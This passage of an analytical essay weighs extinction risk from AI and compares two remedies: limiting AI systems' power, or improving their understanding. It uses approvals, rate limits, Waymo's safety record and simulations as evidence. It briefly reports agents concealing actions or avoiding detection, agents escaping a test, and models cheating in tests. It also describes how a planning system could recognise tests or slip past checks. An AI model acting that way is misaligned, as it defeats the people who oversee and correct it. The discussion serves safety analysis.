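They gave no numbers, but an example shows how much recovery matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe this century. If humanity then has a 99 percent chance of avoiding permanent loss, the total risk of permanent loss is 0.1 percent. If it has only a 90 percent chance, the risk is 1 percent. Nobody can measure the chance of recovery well, because no modern civilisation has collapsed worldwide.

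A slow recovery is not a permanent collapse, however. If 820,000 survivors increased by 1 percent a year, they would need about 930 years to return to 8.2 billion. Populations without modern medicine and farming usually grow more slowly, so the recovery might take several thousand years. To show that the collapse would be permanent, someone would have to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, for instance because they had lost a resource they could not replace.

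### Disasters that compound

A smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next disaster. The RAND team acknowledged this, according to The Sociable, and thought there could be a high risk of extinction even if enough people survived to continue the species. Suppose the survivors have a 5 percent chance of dying out in each century until they recover. The risk is about 10 percent if recovery takes two centuries and 40 percent if it takes ten:

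1 − 0.95^2 ≈ 0.10

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The most plausible way for a dumb system to contribute to extinction is to start a nuclear war by mistake and play no further part, with a disease or a volcanic eruption killing the survivors centuries later. But the 5 percent figure is invented, and the risk would probably fall as the population grew and spread out.

Disasters can also compound much sooner. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a paper by Nick Ritchie of the University of York, argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures far beyond the places hit, because the world's food, water, energy and financial systems are closely linked and have little spare capacity. Governments would be less able to respond just as the demands on them increased.

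A failure can also make itself worse, as Sienicki and Sienicki noted. If telephone networks stop working, repair crews cannot coordinate, so the networks stay broken longer. Backups may not help if they rely on the same networks.

Three separate disasters that each killed 99 percent of the people still alive would leave only 8,200:

8,200,000,000 × 0.01^3 = 8,200

This could exaggerate the danger, because people on a remote island might be well placed to survive all three. It could also understate it, because hunger makes people less able to resist disease. The RAND team's example was an engineered disease followed by nuclear strikes on any surviving population centres. The disease might then not need to kill more than 99 percent of people. But somebody would have to find and target those centres, so this combination needs a planner. A dumb system could cause combined disasters only by coincidence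 or because one led to another.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggested a less direct route, in which AI acts as a "risk factor" that makes other existential risks more likely or harder to deal with. Rivalry over AI might, for example, make countries less willing to cooperate and more likely to fight. AI does not need general intelligence to have such effects, and they argued that existing systems already had some of them. They presented the idea as a hypothesis and did not estimate how large the effects were. If they are right, AI could slightly raise the risk of extinction even if it never killed anyone directly.

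### RAND's critics

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies and publicises such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the study had examined too few ways an AI could cause extinction. It argued that an advanced AI would not be limited to nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, and that people cannot predict what something much more intelligent than them would do.

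The objection is logically sound, because failing to find a method among three candidates does not prove that none exists. A reader replied that the critics should then describe a method of their own. That is reasonable, since otherwise no study could count against the risk. The objection is weaker for dumb systems, because they cannot invent methods. They can use only those that people have built or that arise by accident, and people can list a fair number of these. That list could still omit something, such as a machine that copies itself or a slow form of pollution.

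The critics also thought that RAND had ignored the greatest danger, that an AI might take control before killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that had won control in this way could later kill everyone by any method and over any length of time, even by ordering some people to kill others.

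A conqueror needs to make threats, accept a surrender and give orders, and a dumb system can do none of these. If the Dutch had surrendered to a faulty bombing program, it would have kept bombing until it ran out of bombs. This part of the criticism may seriously weaken RAND's conclusions about very capable AI, but it is no reason to think a dumb system could cause extinction.

### Destroying the people it depends on

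AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself. It was responding to the fear that a hostile AI might kill all humans in the same second. Data centres need electricity from a grid that people run and repair. Their specialised chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the knowledge needed to do this exists only in engineers' heads.

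An AI might learn to do all this work itself. But it could not be sure of succeeding without practice, and people would probably notice if it started making chips or running its own power grid. It could try to force or persuade the right engineers to help, but they work for many companies in many countries. A commenter objected that the essay overstated these difficulties because it did not try to solve them from the AI's point of view. A capable planner might, for example, stockpile spare chips or keep a few engineers alive.

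The argument gives an AI a reason to spare people only if the AI can foresee what would happen without them and cares about the future. AI Impacts acknowledged the second condition by limiting the argument to systems with long-term goals. Suppose a program runs a bottle factory that makes 1 million bottles a year and could do so for 50 years. The program could make 3 million bottles in the next year by switching off the ventilation to save power for the machines, but this would kill the staff, and the factory would then break down.

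A program that counted 50 years of production would keep the staff alive, because that would yield 50 million bottles instead of 3 million. If it counted only the next year, it would kill them, even if it correctly predicted everything that would follow. A dumb program might have no information about the staff. If its tests showed that output rose when the ventilation was off, it would switch the ventilation off, killing the staff, and would later fail because no one was left to repair it.

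A missile launch is over within an hour, so an AI system breaking down afterwards would not protect anyone from it. A breakdown would give much more protection if the system had to search for isolated communities over several years. The RAND team thought that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once a pandemic had killed enough people, leaving the AI unable to pursue the survivors.

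This protection will weaken as machines take over more of the maintenance. If robots ran the power stations and replaced worn-out parts, a system that was killing people by mistake could carry on after its engineers were dead. It could do so without having planned for it, because people would already have automated the repairs.

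## Less power or more intelligence as the remedy

People can make a powerful system safer by limiting what it can do, or by improving its understanding of what it is doing. For example, the manufacturer of a hospital drug pump could fit a valve that limits the drug to a safe hourly dose, or write better software for calculating the dose. Both would prevent overdoses, but the valve is much easier to check. An engineer can confirm in an afternoon that it closes. To show with 95 percent confidence that the software makes fewer than one dangerous error per million hours, the manufacturer would have to run it for about 3 million hours without one. That would take 342 years with one pump, or about four months with 1,000.

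The valve will also hold back an unusually large dose that a patient urgently needs, even when the software has calculated it correctly. Limits on power reduce the harm from wrong actions but cause more failures to act when action is needed, as the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot crews did in 2003. Better understanding can reduce both kinds of error.

### How limits on power work and fail

Narrow permissions give a system access only to what its task requires, a principle that engineers call "least privilege". If an agent that writes sales reports has a password that lets it read a database but not change it, it can't delete the data however badly it misjudges the situation. This doesn't work when the task requires a dangerous permission. In Gray Swan's storage test, the agent had to be able to delete files to do its job, and it deleted one that another team was using. Designers can also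 widen permissions without adding matching safeguards, as Boeing did when it more than quadrupled the distance that MCAS could move the tail in a single activation.

Required approval makes a system wait for a person to agree before it acts, so it depends on that person having enough time and information to judge. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and 1 in 10,000 would do serious harm, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each will work almost seven hours a day and see a harmful one about every 50 days. The reviewer could easily get bored and start approving requests out of habit. If careful reviewers catch 95 percent of harmful requests and bored ones catch 20 percent, boredom raises the share that get through from 5 to 80 percent, even though a person still approves every action the agent takes.

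A company can reduce this problem by requiring approval only for actions that nobody can undo. If that leaves two requests a day, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on each. A fixed rule, such as "ask before every deletion", is safer than letting the agent decide which actions are dangerous, because an agent that has mistaken a live database for a test one will treat deleting it as safe.

Limits on rate and total effect work even when nobody is paying attention, but a rate limit only slows the damage, while a limit on total effect stops it. An agent that may delete ten files an hour will delete 30 if people take three hours to notice a fault. If it may delete only 20 files before a person renews its permission, it will stop at 20. Such limits fail if they are set on the wrong quantity, such as the number of commands, since one command can erase a whole database. They also fail if they apply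 to each agent separately, as a limit on each weapon in a swarm would. Somebody also has to enforce them, which Knight Capital did not do with its $2 million limit.

An independent check uses a second person or system to look for errors. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 task out of 1,000 and a checker catches 95 percent of them, one gets through in every 20,000 tasks. But suppose that half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares. The rate is then:

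0.001 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.000525

That is about one in 1,900 tasks, so the check prevents slightly less than half of the mistakes. A checker that runs on the same AI model as the agent is especially likely to have this weakness.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a general case for limiting the power of AI systems in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they meant that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

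Narayanan and Kapoor thought the word "intelligence" had confused the debate, and separated a system's capability from its power. In their view, people dominate the world because of their tools, not raw intelligence, so policy should pay more attention to the power people give AI than to how clever it is. They predicted that control would stay mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing share of human work would consist of controlling AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They listed several ways to control AI besides having a person approve each decision, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers, least privilege and mathematical proofs that software meets its specification.

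They also argued against relying on nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced AI in few hands, because it creates single points of failure. This is a good argument when the systems are dumb. If governments allowed only two AI models and each ran half the world's hospitals, a blind spot in one model could affect half the world's patients.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics mainly about whether capability leads to power. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who worry about superintelligence think a more capable model will more or less inevitably become more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to regard AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's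 policy conclusions may be correct.

A more radical objection is that every complex system contains some flaw that gives access to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence will find it. Luuk conceded that if this is true, limits on what AI controls are ultimately useless and the only remedy left is to give AI safe aims. But he did not think this claim followed from superintelligence. The machine would have to find the flaw, obtain the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do each of these depends on how people have built the particular system.

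The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 give the critics some support because they got past their limits without being superintelligent. However, the network was less isolated than the testers assumed, so the escape is better evidence that weak limits fail than that all limits do. A system that can't plan will not look for flaws in its limits, though it may come across one by accident. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy is therefore most convincing for dumb systems, whether or not it works for superintelligent ones.

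### Luuk's simulations of required approval

Luuk tested how approvals affect simulated agents that search for useful ideas. In the digital version, there were 1,000 ideas, 900 of them certain to be useless. An agent could test some ideas only after it had confirmed others. Luuk required approval for ten ideas that many others depended on, which made each of the ten take 20 times as long to test. The table shows the average time, over 100 runs, that three kinds of agent took to make all the discoveries they could.

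| Agent | Chance of deliberately picking the best idea | Time without approvals | Time with approvals | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent | 90% | 10.5 | 51.5 | 4.9 times |
| Ordinary | 10% | 90.3 | 146 | 1.6 times |
| Almost random | 0.09% | 814 | 927 | 1.1 times |

Approvals cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent wasted hardly any time on useless ideas, so with approvals it spent most of its time waiting. The ordinary agent was already wasting most of its time, so the waiting made less difference. In a physical version, where each test took 100 times as long and approval multiplied that by five, the advantage fell from 8.9 to 5.5 times.

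Approvals delayed the almost random agent more than the superintelligent one, by 113 units of time compared with 41. The almost random agent slowed down by only 14 percent because it was so slow to begin with.

The simulations provide little evidence about the dumb-AI scenario. They measure how long an agent takes to discover new abilities, while a dumb launch system already has the ability to do harm. They also treat approval only as a delay, so nobody ever refuses a request, though the chance to refuse is the main reason to require human approval for a dangerous machine. Luuk himself wrote that the simulations were not an empirical model of real AI systems.

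The value of delaying a dumb system depends on what people can find out in the meantime. In November 1979, officers at NORAD needed only minutes to establish that a missile alarm was false. A compulsory ten-minute wait would probably have stopped an automatic launcher from acting on that alarm, but it would have used up a third of the warning time for a real attack by land-based missiles.

Luuk's results also raise the possibility of limiting intelligence instead. Replacing the superintelligent agent with an ordinary one increased the time from 10.5 to 90.3 units, a much longer delay than the approvals caused. He rejected this as the main remedy, partly because a less intelligent system is less useful and somebody else would build a better one. Limiting intelligence would also not reduce harm that comes from control alone.

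### Waymo as a test of better understanding

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has some of the best evidence that software can prevent accidents by understanding its surroundings better. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95 percent less common.

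These are the company's own figures, but independent researchers have also found a large reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The size of the benefit in each city is much less certain. The institute found crash rates 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's figures, injury crashes fell most in San Francisco of the three cities, by 90 percent. The two studies may have counted different kinds of crash.

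Waymo's comparison also leaves out human driving on freeways, where its cars had problems. In April and May 2026, the company recorded 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. It recalled the software and kept nearly 4,000 cars off freeways, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). After making changes, it began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

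The changes did not solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered the same active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In San Francisco, another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them. It did so by restricting Waymo's permit, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. The company said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

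Waymo tried to improve how the software handled construction zones, and when this failed, the regulator restricted what the cars were allowed to do. The restriction immediately removed the danger that driverless cars posed on California's freeways, without anyone having to find the fault. But its net effect on safety is unclear, because human drivers also crash and some passengers will now be driven on freeways by people instead.

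### How a good average can hide a shared fault

Waymo's cars run much the same software, so they tend to make the same mistakes, as identical weapons do. But a successful fix can also reach every car within days, while nobody can retrain millions of human drivers that quickly.

A rare fault may hardly affect the average. Imagine a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year. At Waymo's rate it would have 67 injury crashes a year, compared with 377 for human drivers. Now add a shared fault that causes 1,000 injury crashes on a single day, once every ten years on average. The yearly average becomes:

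67 + 1,000 / 10 = 167

The fleet would still have 56 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But there is an 81 percent chance that two years of records would not include such a day, in which case they would show the full 82 percent reduction and no sign of the fault.

Most people might reasonably accept these cars, even with the bad day, because the cars would prevent far more injuries than they caused. The harm on the bad day is also limited, since 4,000 cars can cause only so many crashes before people stop them. An automatic nuclear launcher with an equally good average could kill hundreds of millions of people on its bad day.

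A long record is also weaker evidence if the system keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. He also pointed out that remote staff help the cars when they have problems, so the record partly reflects human judgement. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This restriction limits the cars' power and probably explains some of their success.

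### The dilemma of greater intelligence

A system that understands the world better will avoid some accidents, but it may also become able to misbehave on purpose. A drug pump can't hide its mistakes from a nurse because it has no concept of nurses, but a system that understands how people supervise it can notice when they are not looking. This has already happened to some extent. In more than half of the incidents in METR's catalogue, agents took steps to conceal something or avoid detection.

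Suppose better reasoning cuts a system's yearly chance of a catastrophic accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but introduces a 0.5 percent chance that the system causes a catastrophe deliberately. The total still falls, from 1 to 0.6 percent. If the chance of a deliberate catastrophe were above 0.9 percent, better reasoning would make the system more dangerous. Engineers can use tests to estimate the risk of accidents, at least roughly, but a system that plans might recognise the tests and behave well because of that.

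Planning also makes limits on power less reliable. Three independent checks that each miss a tenth of accidental errors together miss one in 1,000. But a system that can work out what the checks look for may find an action that passes all three and use it every time. So systems that need limits less often, because they make fewer mistakes, are also the most able to get around them.

However, more capable models do not always misbehave more. In Gray Swan's tests, some of the strongest models cheated far less often than weaker ones, so training clearly matters as well as capability. The dilemma is also weaker for narrow systems, because engineers can add knowledge, in the terms of Luuk's formula, without adding much intelligence. For example, they can train a self-driving car to recognise traffic cones without teaching it to deceive the DMV.

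But extra knowledge helps mainly with hazards that the engineers know about. A car trained to recognise every kind of roadworks may still respond wrongly when a police officer closes the road by waving a torch. General reasoning would help in such cases, but it also makes deliberate misbehaviour possible.

### Combining the two remedies

People can combine the remedies by giving a system more power only as evidence of its competence accumulates. California's rules for driverless vehicles work this way. A manufacturer has to test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Regulators can then extend the permission gradually. A California Public Utilities Commission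 document shows that the Department of Motor Vehicles enlarged Waymo's approved area in Northern California in November 2025.

The required mileage is too short to show that a car is safe. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, the chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash is:

e^(−3.77 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

Even a car with ten times that crash rate would have a 15 percent chance of completing the phase without an injury crash. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car was no worse than human drivers, a manufacturer would need about 800,000 miles without one. Mileage is only part of what manufacturers must provide, but these figures suggest that regulators should keep the first deployments small and continue to monitor them. Sienicki and Sienicki noted that even limited systems can be hard to control when people use enough of them, so the number of copies needs to grow gradually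 too.

Some limits should stay in place however competent the system becomes. California's new rules let emergency officials order a company's driverless cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The cars can comply without detecting a fire or a gas leak, because they need only the location of the boundary. A car at 30 miles an hour could still cover a mile before the deadline.

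Luuk recommended that AI agents only advise by default, with explicit approval, rate limits and records for anything they do by themselves. This lets people use an intelligent system's judgement without giving it much power. It protects people less if they follow the advice automatically, as Shanahan worried military commanders might.

Giving AI systems permission gradually works only if their early mistakes are small enough to learn from. Waymo's cars could drive into a closed lane, and the regulator could respond before anyone was hurt. A nuclear launch system can't be tried out this way, because no real war would be small enough to serve as practice.
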